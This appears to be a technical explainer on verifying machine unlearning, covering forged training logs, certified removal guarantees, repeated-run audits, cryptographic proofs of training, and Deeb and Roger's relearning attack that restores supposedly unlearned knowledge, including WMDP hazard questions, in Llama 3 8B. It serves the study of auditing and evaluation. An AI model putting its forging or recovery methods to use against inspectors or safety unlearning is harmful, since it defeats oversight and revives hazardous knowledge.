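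In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, no error exceeded $10^{-6}$. The largest came from a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained on film reviews. Varying the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of ten, and bigger models did not have consistently bigger errors. Lower precision, which developers use to speed up training, affected the error far more. The table gives the largest errors in two 16-bit formats, of which bfloat16 keeps fewer digits.

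| Model and data | Weights | Error in float16 | Error in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | $4.2\times10^{-6}$ | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 61,706 | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ | $6.6\times10^{-5}$ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | $4.7\times10^{-5}$ | not given |
| VGGmini, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | $7.4\times10^{-5}$ | $6.0\times10^{-4}$ |

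The 32-bit error for LeNet-5 also rose, from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$, when the inspector's graphics card differed from the trainer's. With auto-tuning off, the error on a single card fell to exactly zero, as Baluta's argument requires, but the error between the two cards was $10^{-6}$.

Suliman and colleagues then used the published methods to forge steps in the same logs. When the company had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error for every model in 32-bit and float16 arithmetic. In bfloat16, it was about 100 times the largest reproduction error. An inspector who had measured the reproduction error beforehand would catch all of these forgeries.

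Replacing a single example gave less consistent results, with errors from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error, depending on how well the model had already learned the example. With batches of 2,000 and a learning rate of 0.01, keeping the error within $10^{-8}$ requires the gradients of the example and its substitute to differ by no more than 0.002. Two well-learned examples can easily meet that condition because both gradients are close to zero. Early in training, most gradients are large and a good substitute is hard to find, yet the forger has to hide every use of the example, including the one in the first epoch.

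The exception was bfloat16 with batches of 100. In that setting, forging a single example produced errors either as small as the reproduction error or about ten times larger, depending on the example and the stage of training. An inspector could easily mistake such a forgery for an honest log.

Whether whole-batch forgeries can be detected also depends on which measurements one trusts. On LeNet-5, the figures from Suliman and colleagues imply 32-bit forging errors of roughly $10^{-4}$ or more, whereas Thudi and colleagues reported about $10^{-6}$ with batches of 1,000. An error of $10^{-6}$ would still be obvious on a single card, but it is no larger than the error between two cards in honest recomputation with auto-tuning off.

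Choosing a tolerance is therefore difficult. An inspector who measures an error of $10^{-8}$ on their own card and sets the tolerance there would reject a genuine log from a company that trained on a different card. Raising the tolerance would let in forgeries that a stricter check would have caught. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to control differences in results between the trainer's and the auditor's graphics cards, which would allow a tighter tolerance without requiring identical machines.

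The inspector also has to recompute every step, because a forged log does not show which steps the company altered. If a run has 10,000 steps and ten of them used the withdrawn record, an inspector who recomputes a random 1% of the steps has only about a 10% chance of checking at least one of the ten. Suliman and colleagues concede that a full check may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data.

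### Constructing an exact substitute

The published forging methods search existing data for a batch that can closely substitute for the original. A company might do better by calculating what properties a substitute would need. Suliman and colleagues study this approach for fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

They prove that, with a batch size of 1, two different examples cannot have the same gradient if each has a single class label. Adding an intercept $c$ to the one-weight model from the previous section shows why. The model now predicts $wx + c$, with error $e = wx + c - y$, and its gradient has two components, $xe$ for the weight and $e$ for the intercept. Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, and $y$ then follows from $e$. At $w = 1$ and $c = 0$, the examples (2, 1) and (1, −1), which used to have the same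 gradient, now have gradients (2, 1) and (2, 2).

The division fails when $e$ is zero, and the general proof has a similar gap. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If two different images with the same label give every unit in the first layer a negative input, neither image changes that layer's weights, and the later layers receive identical input from both. The two images then produce the same gradients. This should be rare in a working network.

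Larger batches make exact forgery possible, at least on paper. Let each image have $d$ pixels, let the batch contain $b$ images and let the first layer have $d_1$ units. The forger adds a small change to every pixel, which gives $db$ unknowns. The changes must leave the input to every first-layer unit as it was, so that everything later in the network stays the same. That takes $d_1b$ equations. They must also cancel out in the gradient of the first layer's weights, which takes another $d_1d$. All of these equations are linear, so infinitely many solutions exist whenever

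$$db > d_1(d+b).$$

For a batch of 32 MNIST digits of 784 pixels each and a first layer of eight units, there are 25,088 unknowns and 6,528 equations. Suliman and colleagues constructed such a batch with an error of about $10^{-7}$. With 100 units there would be 81,600 equations, more than the number of unknowns, so the argument would no longer guarantee a solution for a batch of this size.

However, the pixel values in these solutions can be any real numbers, while a stored image has whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. An inspector could immediately reject a batch with fractional or negative pixels. For single-layer networks, Suliman and colleagues can also construct batches with different labels, but a label in such a batch might not name a single class. They know of no efficient way to find a solution made up of valid images with valid labels.

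They searched exhaustively for exact forgeries on toy problems with four-pixel images, three classes and between two and six brightness levels. None of the completed searches found one, and the largest covered about 7.6 million batches. They conjecture, but do not prove, that finding an exact forgery for realistic images is computationally infeasible. The toy searches are weak evidence either way, because such small problems offer few batches to choose from.

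### How rare a substitute is

Dixit and colleagues bound the volume of possible substitutes by a multiple of $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, and this bound covers every data point, real or invented. A data point can change in $d$ directions, $r$ of which barely affect its gradient. In effect, the bound lets a substitute vary freely in those $r$ directions and confines it to a width of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in each of the others.

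For linear regression, Dixit and colleagues show that $r = 2$. With ten-dimensional data and a tolerance of 0.001,

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2} = (10^{-3})^{(10-2)/2} = 10^{-12},$$

up to constants that depend on the model and the data. If the constant were 1 and the data were spread evenly over a region of volume 1, a random draw would give a usable substitute about once in a trillion attempts. The bound is weaker when $r$ is close to $d$. This may happen with examples that the model has learned well, since their gradients are close to zero and change little when the example changes. Suliman and colleagues found that examples of this kind were the easiest to forge.

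Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would need highly unusual data, which an inspector could find by running statistical tests on the claimed batches. This is plausible when a company replaces whole batches. But one invented example among thousands of real ones would hardly affect a batch's statistics, and a substitute can be rare without looking strange. For example, the company could substitute a copy of the withdrawn photograph with one pixel changed by a single brightness level. With a batch of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.01, if the gradient changes by as much as the image does, the resulting weights would differ by about $4\times10^{-8}$, which is less than the honest error between two graphics cards. To catch this, the inspector would have to compare the claimed data with the withdrawn photograph itself.

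The bound covers forging a single training step, including one that uses a batch, but does not establish how hard it is to forge a run of many steps. If the recorded checkpoints must stay unchanged, the forger has another condition to meet for every step that used the withdrawn record. If the forger can also invent new checkpoints, a longer run gives them more freedom, because only the last checkpoint has to match the model.

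*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* describes an attack of this second sort, which Suliman and colleagues summarise. The company writes false checkpoints that lie closer together than the tolerance and claims a learning rate so small that no data would move the weights noticeably. Every recomputed step then falls within the tolerance, whatever data is listed in the log. The company has to know the tolerance in advance, and the tiny learning rate might arouse suspicion. A strict inspector also makes the attack harder, because a smaller tolerance requires more false checkpoints. If the starting and final weights are 10 apart, a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ requires 100,000 false checkpoints and $10^{-8}$ requires a billion.

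### Why forgeries can exist and still be hard to find

These results are consistent with the theorem of Thudi and colleagues, which relies on averages over large batches. If updates from single examples are typically about 0.01 away from their mean, averages over batches of 1,000 are still about $3\times10^{-4}$ away, and getting within $10^{-8}$ would take batches of a trillion examples. Trying more batches of the same size barely helps, because a substitute has to match in tens of thousands of weights at once. When Baluta doubled the number of candidate batches from 400 to 800, the average error improved by less than $10^{-5}$. The theorem still holds at a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, but no company could collect enough data to use it. Dixit and colleagues mostly consider replacing one point with another, where the forger can't benefit from averaging. Their bound shows that substitutes are rare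 but doesn't rule them out.

Counting the possible batches shows how much depends on where the substitutes may come from. LeNet-5 has 61,706 weights, so at 32 bits each, a training step can end in fewer than $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ different sets of weights. The 60,000 images in MNIST can form only about $2^{7{,}300}$ different batches of 1,000. If each batch led to a randomly chosen set of weights, almost certainly no two batches would lead to the same one. But if the company may use any 784 valid pixel values as an image, there are more than $2^{6{,}000{,}000}$ batches. That is far more than the number of possible sets of weights, so some different batches must lead to exactly the same weights.

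Exact forgeries made of valid pixel values therefore exist, even when an inspector uses deterministic arithmetic. However, almost all of the images in this count would look like television static, and a company can't use the count to find a matching pair or to match a batch it has already used. Forgeries made from natural data usually leave an error that a careful inspector can measure, and attempts to remove the error by constructing data have so far produced invalid images. The known exceptions are forgeries of single examples in low precision and near-copies of the withdrawn record.

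### Checking a log and checking final weights

All three replies require more than the final weights. Baluta tests gradients at recorded checkpoints, and Suliman and colleagues recompute the step from one checkpoint to the next. Dixit and colleagues compare gradients at weights that the original run passed through. An inspector who has only the final weights has no recorded step to check, so none of this work makes it possible to certify unlearning from those weights alone.

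It also matters when the company hands over its log. Baluta imagines a company that publishes a model and produces a log only after somebody claims that it used their data. If the company had published only the weights, it could invent a dataset and checkpoints to match them. If it had published the checkpoints and named its dataset at the outset, it could change only which examples it claims to have used at each step. The parity test covers this second case. A regulator relying on such checks would have to collect the log before any dispute arises. The same checks apply to Kong and colleagues' proposal to dispute membership claims with forged logs, but again only if the other side can inspect a log.

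A complete log takes a lot of storage because the company has to save every weight after every training step. For the largest network in Baluta's experiments, which has 5.7 million weights, one epoch of some 780 steps would fill about 18 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. For a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, a single checkpoint takes about 800 gigabytes even at 16 bits per weight. Baluta notes that developers commonly save a checkpoint only every 100 or 1,000 steps. Baluta also notes that an inspector would need to see the whole training set, which may contain private data.

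An inspector could still run the parity test on the final weights, since the test requires only a model and a dataset. If the weights passed, no two batches from that dataset could produce the same next update, but the company stopped training before making that update.

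## Defining removal by the procedure that was run

If an inspector cannot tell from the final weights whether a company removed someone's data, the inspector can ask which program produced the weights. Thudi and colleagues reached this position through their forging theorem and named differential privacy as the precedent. A program that publishes statistics about people is differentially private if its random output has nearly the same distribution with or without any one person's record. A program that adds noise to protect people and one that adds none can both report an average age of 37, so the number does not show which program ran.

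### Two distributions that nobody can tell apart

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to deletion in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Their guarantee is that nobody can distinguish a model after removal from one that never saw the data.

Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $U$ the unlearning algorithm, $D$ the dataset and $D_f$ the forget set. Both algorithms use randomness, so the unlearned model $X = U(A(D), D, D_f)$ and the retrained model $Y = A(D \setminus D_f)$ are both random. The unlearning algorithm is certified with parameters ε and δ if, for every forget set and every set $S$ of possible weights,

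$$\Pr[X \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[Y \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[Y \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[X \in S] + \delta .$$

Researchers call $X$ and $Y$ (ε, δ)-indistinguishable when both inequalities hold. If both parameters are zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an outcome that occurs in 10% of retraining runs may occur in up to 27% of unlearning runs. The δ term allows for outcomes that exceed this ratio, and developers set it very low, for example at $10^{-5}$.

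Suppose a model has one weight, which retraining sets to 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, while an unlearning algorithm sets it to 0 with probability 0.1 and to 1 with probability 0.9. Retraining can produce either value, so either output of the algorithm satisfies the reachability definition. But the value 1 is 1.8 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, and the value 0 is 5 times as likely after retraining as after unlearning. With δ = 0, $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least the larger ratio, so the smallest possible ε is ln 5, about 1.61.

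Suppose an inspector receives a model with weight 1 and wants to know whether the company retrained it or used the unlearning algorithm. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the company used the unlearning algorithm rises to 64%, whereas a weight of 0 would have lowered it to 17%. Either result is too weak to serve as a certificate, because ε describes how likely each weight is and the inspector has seen only one draw. An inspector who could run the unlearning algorithm 20 times would get weight 1 about 18 times. Retraining 20 times would give weight 1 at least 18 times with a probability of only about 1 in 5,000.

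Ayush Sekhari and colleagues (2021) later compared the unlearned model not with an ordinarily retrained one but with the output of the unlearning algorithm when it is run with nothing to remove, after training on the retain set. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows either comparison, since it requires only that some algorithm without access to the forget set have nearly the same output distribution as the unlearning algorithm.

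This last version is looser than the original. An algorithm that always sets every weight to zero satisfies it with ε = 0, although no ordinary retraining run would produce those weights. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, point out that even the original version has trivial solutions, such as a training algorithm and an unlearning algorithm that both return random weights. A certificate limits the traces of the forget set but does not ensure that the model is useful, so accuracy has to be measured separately. Guo and colleagues call their guarantee very strong and say that weaker notions may meet a data owner's expectations equally well in practice.

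The guarantee covers any test run on the weights, since processing the weights cannot add information about how they were produced. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, question how useful the guarantee is for a particular pair of models. They altered forget-set images very slightly and found that an unlearned model sometimes still recognised the altered image when a retrained model did not. On CIFAR-10, this happened for more than 7% of the forget set.

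Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement of this kind is inevitable for certified models, but the probability in their theorem is at most $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, which is about 3 in 100,000 for ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$. That is too small to explain a 7% effect, and it gives little reason to distrust a certificate of that strength.

### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Guo and colleagues could certify removal only for linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. Regularised models of this kind have a single best set of weights. Deleting a few examples changes those weights slightly, and a proof can bound the change. Training a neural network can end at many different sets of weights, so a small change in the data may lead to a very different model.

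Mu and Klabjan get around this by resuming training from an earlier point, before the two possible histories have moved far apart. Their method, rewind-to-delete, has four steps:

1. The developer trains for $T$ steps, using the whole dataset at every step, and saves the checkpoint from $K$ steps before the end.
2. The developer adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) with standard deviation σ to every final weight, and deploys the noisy model.
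3. When a deletion request arrives, the developer loads the saved checkpoint and trains for $K$ steps on the retain set alone.
4. The developer adds fresh noise of the same size and deploys the result.

A developer who saved no checkpoint can compute one by solving for the weights that each training step started from, if the learning rate was small enough.

The saved checkpoint still carries the influence of the forget set, because the developer trained it on the full data. Noise has to hide what remains of that influence. Suppose that, before the noise, the unlearned weights lie within a distance Δ of the weights that full retraining would give. By a standard result from differential privacy, it is enough to set

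$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

which for ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$ is about 4.8 times Δ. Two bell curves that wide, with centres only Δ apart, overlap almost completely.

Most of the proof goes into bounding Δ. If the dataset has $n$ examples and the developer removes $m$ of them, Mu and Klabjan show that

$$\Delta = \frac{2mG}{Ln}\Big[\Big(1+\frac{\eta L n}{n-m}\Big)^{T-K}-1\Big](1+\eta L)^{K},$$

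where η is the learning rate, $G$ is the greatest length any example's gradient can have, and $L$ limits how quickly gradients change as the weights move. If the developer rewinds all the way ($K = T$), the bracket is zero. The method is then full retraining and needs no noise.

For shorter rewinds, the bound grows exponentially with the length of training. With $\eta L = 0.01$, a forget set of 1% of the data, and a rewind of 74% of the steps, going from 100 training steps to 1,000 raises the required noise by a factor of about 32,000. Real training runs may stay much closer together than this worst-case bound allows, but the certificate depends on the bound.

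The experiments depart from the proof. Mu and Klabjan trained on large minibatches because using the whole dataset at each step took too much compute, and they estimated $L$ and $G$ by sampling. A sampled maximum can be lower than the true one, which would make the noise too small for the stated ε. In their main comparison between methods, they gave every certified method the same noise, σ = 0.01, regardless of the ε that implied.

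Mu and Klabjan tested rewind-to-delete on Lacuna-100, a set of photographs of 100 celebrities that the model classifies as male or female. They scored each model from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. On the photographs to be forgotten, the original model scored 0.999, a model retrained without noise scored 0.946, and a model rewound 74% of the way scored 0.900. They treat a larger drop as better unlearning, but the definition sets the retrained model as the target, and the rewound model scored below it. A rival certified method came closer, at 0.956. Part of the extra drop was general damage, since rewinding also lowered the score on new photographs from 0.984 to 0.953.

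### Fine-tuning with noise

Koloskova and colleagues assume nothing about the loss or how the developer trained the original model. The simplest method of this kind is output perturbation. The developer scales the weight vector down, if necessary, to a length of at most $C_0$, and then adds a large amount of noise in one step. Any two models within that limit are at most $2C_0$ apart, so the noise needed for ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$ has a standard deviation of about $9.7C_0$ in every weight. In a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector is then about 1,370 times as long as the longest permitted weight vector.

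Koloskova and colleagues spread the noise over many training steps. In the version they call gradient clipping, the developer first scales the weights to $C_0$ as before. At each of $T$ steps, the developer computes a gradient on the retain set, shortens it to a length of at most $C_1$, takes a step with learning rate γ, and adds noise. Afterwards, the developer fine-tunes the model on the retain set as usual. This fine-tuning cannot weaken the guarantee, because it uses no forget-set data.

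To prove the guarantee, they compare two runs of the method, one starting from the original model and the other from a model trained on the retain set alone. The starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart. Both runs use the same retained data but compute gradients at different weights, so each step can push them up to $2\gamma C_1$ further apart. The noise at each step hides a share of the total distance, and it is enough to set

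$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,\big(C_0 + C_1\gamma T\big)^2 .$$

More steps reduce the noise needed at each one, up to $T = C_0/(\gamma C_1)$. Beyond that, the noise needed per step rises again because the two runs can separate further. With $T = C_0/(\gamma C_1)$, ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$, the noise added over all the steps has a combined standard deviation of about $20C_0$ in every weight, roughly twice that of the noise added once in output perturbation. A variant with strong weight decay also shrinks the old weights and the noise already added at every step.

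Koloskova and colleagues tested the method with ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$ on networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random tenth of the data. On CIFAR-10, it reached 40% accuracy after 10 epochs and 50% after 23, while retraining from scratch took 18 and 30 epochs. In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining within about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that the model kept useful information from its original training.

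Their proof makes that explanation unlikely. It assumes nothing about the two starting models except that neither is longer than $C_0$, so it applies equally if the second run starts from an untrained network. Suppose the method reaches 40% accuracy within ten epochs in 99 runs out of 100 when it starts from the original model. With ε = 1, it must then do so in at least 97 runs out of 100 from an untrained network, so little of the saving can come from what the original model had learned.

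Output perturbation also reached 40% sooner than retraining, after 12 epochs. Its noise swamps the original weights, so a more likely cause than leftover training is that the noisy steps leave the network with random weights on a different scale from those that retraining starts with. If so, the method removes the forget set by removing nearly everything the model learned, and the developer then trains on the retain set again.

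A developer can limit this loss by confining the private data to a small part of the model. Koloskova and colleagues froze a network pretrained on public images and trained only three new final layers on the private data. Unlearning then only had to change those layers, and the certificate still covered the whole model. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, the method needed slightly fewer epochs than retraining to reach 60% accuracy (32 versus 34).

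Training with differential privacy from the start also gives an unlearning guarantee and requires no work at deletion time, but the privacy loss grows with the number of records to be forgotten. If ε is 1 for one record, it is 100 for a group of 100, so the developer has to add far more noise to protect a large forget set. In the same CIFAR-100 test, a differentially private model never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with ε relaxed to 50.

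Koloskova and colleagues list the number of weights as a limitation of their method. The noise goes into every weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, output perturbation would need a noise vector about 300,000 times as long as the longest permitted weight vector.

### An auditor who runs the algorithm repeatedly

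A certificate is reliable only if its proof is correct and its assumptions hold. Sarmasarkar and colleagues offer a way to test a certificate by experiment, similar to the 20 repeated runs in the one-weight example.

The auditor sets aside some data as candidates for the forget set and divides it into batches. For each run, the auditor randomly picks half of the batches as the forget set. The algorithm trains on the forget set and the retain set, then unlearns the forget set. It never uses the other batches. The auditor then examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches were in the forget set. These guesses rely on earlier practice runs, which show how confident unlearned models are about each example when it was in the forget set and when it wasn't. The auditor also knows the initial weights and the order of the training data, but not the noise.

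With two batches, one of which the algorithm trained on and unlearned, the conversion into ε is short. If the algorithm satisfies the definition with δ = 0, either choice leads to a distribution within ε of retraining without both batches. The two possible distributions are therefore within 2ε of each other, and no auditor can guess correctly with a probability above

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+1}.$$

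An auditor who is right 95% of the time over very many runs has shown that $e^{2\varepsilon}$ is at least 19, so ε is at least about 1.47. With fewer runs, the auditor subtracts a margin to account for chance. Sarmasarkar and colleagues report bounds that hold with 95% confidence.

The experiments covered four unlearning methods without applicable guarantees, using CIFAR-100 and the lines spoken by 300 characters in Shakespeare's plays. For CIFAR-100, the forget set was drawn either at random or from image classes that hardly occurred in the retain set.

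| Method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.4 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The bounds above 50 all come from CIFAR-100. On the text, the auditor could barely detect a trace after gradient ascent. The two audits are not quite comparable, because the auditor guessed about 4,500 single images but only 400 longer pieces of text, and dividing the data into smaller pieces allows higher bounds.

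The Hessian-based update uses the curvature of the loss to estimate the weights that retraining would have produced, then adds noise. Its inventors proved a certificate for convex losses, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran it on a neural network, where the proof does not apply. A reader who knew only the algorithm's name would have wrongly believed that the certificate held. The update produced the highest bound of all. Raising the noise tenfold lowered the bound from 142.5 to 0.2, but it also lowered accuracy on new images from 51% to 19%.

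Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited two certified methods, on CIFAR-100 only. For a version of noisy fine-tuning, the lower bound was about zero at every setting, even where the claimed ε was 100,000. The bounds for rewind-to-delete were also very small. The researchers call the contrast with the other four methods a sharp separation.

Some of the difference between 0 and 80 comes from the design of the audit. For the certified methods, the auditor guessed about only six batches of 750 images, and there are 20 ways to choose half of six. By the paper's formula, even naming the right half in all 100 runs would show only that ε is at least about 3.2. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited gradient ascent with batches of 500 images, its bound was no higher than 1.3, compared with about 80 with single images. They chose large batches for the certified methods because the noise leaves too little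 signal in small ones. That is a sensible way to look for a weak trace, but it means 0 and 80 are not measurements on one scale.

The result for rewind-to-delete is even weaker. The required noise grows so fast with training that Sarmasarkar and colleagues kept training short, and the original model reached only about 4% accuracy. That model had probably learned little about individual images that an auditor could detect.

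An audit can refute a guarantee but cannot prove one, because a low bound on ε may mean either that the algorithm removes the data well or that the auditor guesses badly. On two simple convex problems, where much tighter audits are possible, the audit gave bounds of only 0.29 and 1.45 for algorithms with a claimed ε of 5. A high bound refutes only a claim with δ = 0. With thousands of batches, allowing a δ of even $10^{-10}$ would make the test useless, and the certified methods all rely on a positive δ.

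An auditor also needs the algorithm, the data, and enough computing power to repeat the process. For each certified setting, the practice runs alone took 1,000 rounds of training and unlearning, 50 for each of the 20 possible choices, and each round took roughly 45 minutes to an hour on a small network. The company that built a large language model could not afford such an audit for it. An audit also tests only the algorithm, not the model the company deployed.

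### Proving which program ran

Verifiable computation techniques show that a computer executed a stated program on stated inputs. Applied to unlearning, they let others check what a company ran instead of trusting its account, but they do not rule out every way of cheating. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a dishonest company can deceive some verification schemes while retaining information from the data it claims to have unlearned.

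In Weng and colleagues' (2022) method, the company runs unlearning inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that can certify which code it runs. The company can use ordinary training code but needs suitable processors, and the inspector has to trust the chip and its maker.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2022) gave the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning and built a scheme from SNARKs and hash chains. SNARKs are short proofs that a computation was correct, and hash chains make tampering with a sequence of records detectable. The inspector no longer has to trust the hardware, but the company has to produce a proof covering the arithmetic of training, and producing it takes far more computing than the training itself.

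Both schemes let the inspector set the tolerance to zero, so a company can no longer attribute a mismatch to reproduction error. But the company can still choose its own minibatches, so it can train on retained examples that mimic the withdrawn data. *zkUnlearner* identifies this as a gap in both schemes.

The scheme in *zkUnlearner* prevents the company from redrawing minibatches until one resembles the withdrawn data. The company has to draw them using numbers from a verifiable random function, which it can neither predict nor steer. The function also produces a proof that the company used those numbers. A batch could still resemble the withdrawn data by chance.

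In the same framework, the company records a deletion by committing to a table of bits, with a zero for each item to be removed, instead of building a new dataset. The proof shows that every training step combined the data with those bits. The calculation to be proved then stays the same from one request to the next, and outsiders do not learn how many records the company removed. An entry can stand for a whole record, a class label, or a few features, such as the pixels showing a face. The framework covers only exact unlearning, so the company still has to retrain after each request.

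Copies are harder to deal with. If the retain set contains a duplicate of the withdrawn record, or another example with nearly the same gradient, random selection will sooner or later draw it and the model will learn the same thing again. The framework therefore requires the company to prove how closely each selected example's update matches the withdrawn record's, and it flags close matches as suspicious. A flag does not settle what should happen next, because the company may have retouched the withdrawn photograph to keep its influence, or the matching photograph may belong to somebody else who is content for the company to use it.

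Cryptography cannot show where a record came from. In *zkUnlearner*, data owners commit to their own datasets, which prevents the company from later adding records in their name. But a commitment fixes only a dataset's contents, so if a company committed to altered copies of other people's work before training, every later proof would still be valid. The inspector also has to check that the model answering users' questions is the one named in the proof, and that the company is not still using the old model elsewhere.

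For approximate unlearning, the proof would have to cover more than the unlearning steps. The guarantee for rewind-to-delete depends on how the company trained the original model, so the company would have to prove that training too. Noisy fine-tuning can start from any weights, so its proof can leave out the original training. The company would also have to prove every step of fine-tuning done after the unlearning, because otherwise it could train on the forget set again.

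The noise needs the same protection as the choice of batches. Gaussian noise can in principle turn any weights into any others, so a company that picks its own noise can pick values that restore the old model. Publishing the random seed would let an inspector check the noise, but it would also let anyone subtract the final noise, and the certificate depends on nobody being able to do that. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the noise came from a fair source while keeping it secret.

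Even a perfect proof establishes only that the company ran a particular algorithm. If that algorithm was gradient ascent, some of the forget set may still be detectable afterwards, and the CIFAR-100 audit suggests how much. To conclude that the company removed the data, the inspector also needs an argument that the algorithm removes it, such as a certificate whose assumptions hold for the model. Retraining without the data meets this requirement because the new model is never trained on it.

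## Defining removal by what attacks can recover

Someone who has asked a company to delete their records may be satisfied with proof that it retrained its model without them. That proof is less useful to a regulator who worries that a model can explain how to make a toxic molecule, because a model retrained without one chemistry manual may learn the recipe from another. The regulator needs to know what information the model still contains, however the company trained it.

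Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state this position precisely, using the founding year of the World Health Organization as an example. The organisation began in 1948. Suppose it had begun in 1949 instead, and the training text had said so. If an unlearning method removes the fact, the weights it leaves behind should not differ predictably between the two cases. Let $Y$ be the answer, treated as random, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal then means

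$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one random quantity reveals about another. For a question with two equally likely answers, it lies between 0 and 1. If an attacker who reads the unlearned weights can name the right year 90% of the time, the mutual information is at least $1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1$, or about 0.53 bits.

The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Like the distributional definition, it describes what a method does across many possible training histories. A forged log does not help a company meet the definition, because the unchanged weights still reveal the facts.

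### An attacker with stated limits

Nobody can measure this mutual information directly for a large language model, because that would mean training the model many times under each possible answer. Deeb and Roger instead measure how often an attacker recovers the answer. The result depends on the attacker, so a testable definition has to state the attacker's access, data and computing power. It also needs a model that never held the knowledge as a baseline, because some attacks would produce right answers from any model.

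Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of permitted attacks, $T$ the attacker's data and $V$ the facts being tested. Let $M_u$ be the unlearned model and $M_0$ the baseline. The knowledge counts as removed, within a margin $\tau$, if

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \mathrm{Acc}_V\big(a(M_u,T)\big) \;\le\; \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \mathrm{Acc}_V\big(a(M_0,T)\big) + \tau ,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_V$ is accuracy on the tested facts. An attacker who simply looked up the answers would do equally well with both models, so that attack would not count against the unlearning.

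Certified unlearning limits how much more an attack can recover from the unlearned model's weights than from those of a model retrained on the retain set, because its guarantee covers any test run on the weights.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use the same baseline but limit how far the attacker may move the weights. They call forgetting shallow if nearby weights would bring the lost knowledge back. In one test, they unlearned a class of CIFAR-10 images and then let a recovery attack move the weights by a distance of up to 0.4. Under this attack, models unlearned by gradient ascent behaved very differently from a retrained model, while a model fine-tuned on the retain set behaved much like it. The images of that class had been altered to make them hard to learn from, so the result may not carry over to ordinary data. The paper also derives a limit on what an attacker can recover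 from nearby weights after certified unlearning.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger's test gives the attacker the weights and most of the facts that the developer tried to remove. With a collection of dated events, it works as follows:

1. The tester collects facts that the model holds and that do not help anyone to guess one another, such as that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the game Pac-Man came out in 1980.
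2. The tester divides the facts at random into five groups of 157, gives four groups to the attacker and holds back the fifth.
3. The developer unlearns all five groups, using plain sentences that state the facts.
4. The attacker trains the unlearned model further on multiple-choice questions about the four groups.
5. The tester asks the model multiple-choice questions about the fifth group.

If the unlearning only suppressed the facts, training on four of the five groups should also make the fifth recoverable. The attacker's data does not contain the fifth group's answers, so the attack cannot teach them directly. Deeb and Roger ran the attack for up to six passes through the data at six learning rates, kept the best result, and repeated the test with another group held back.

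They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with eight billion weights. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activity on forget-set text and keeps it steady on other text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For the main results, they allowed each method to lower accuracy on the material to be kept by at most 5%.

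Three collections contained facts from pretraining, the initial training on a large amount of text. One held the dated events, and another came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. The third came from WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks. Many WMDP questions overlap heavily, so Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of 3,260.

Gradient difference and RMU sharply lowered accuracy on these facts, but the attack then restored it nearly to its original level. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate of at least 88% for all three methods on all three pretrained collections. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out group after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training.

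Even a model that only guesses has a recovery rate above zero, because guessing among four options gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. That is about 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

The need to preserve other abilities does not explain the failure. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered much of the accuracy on the dated events.

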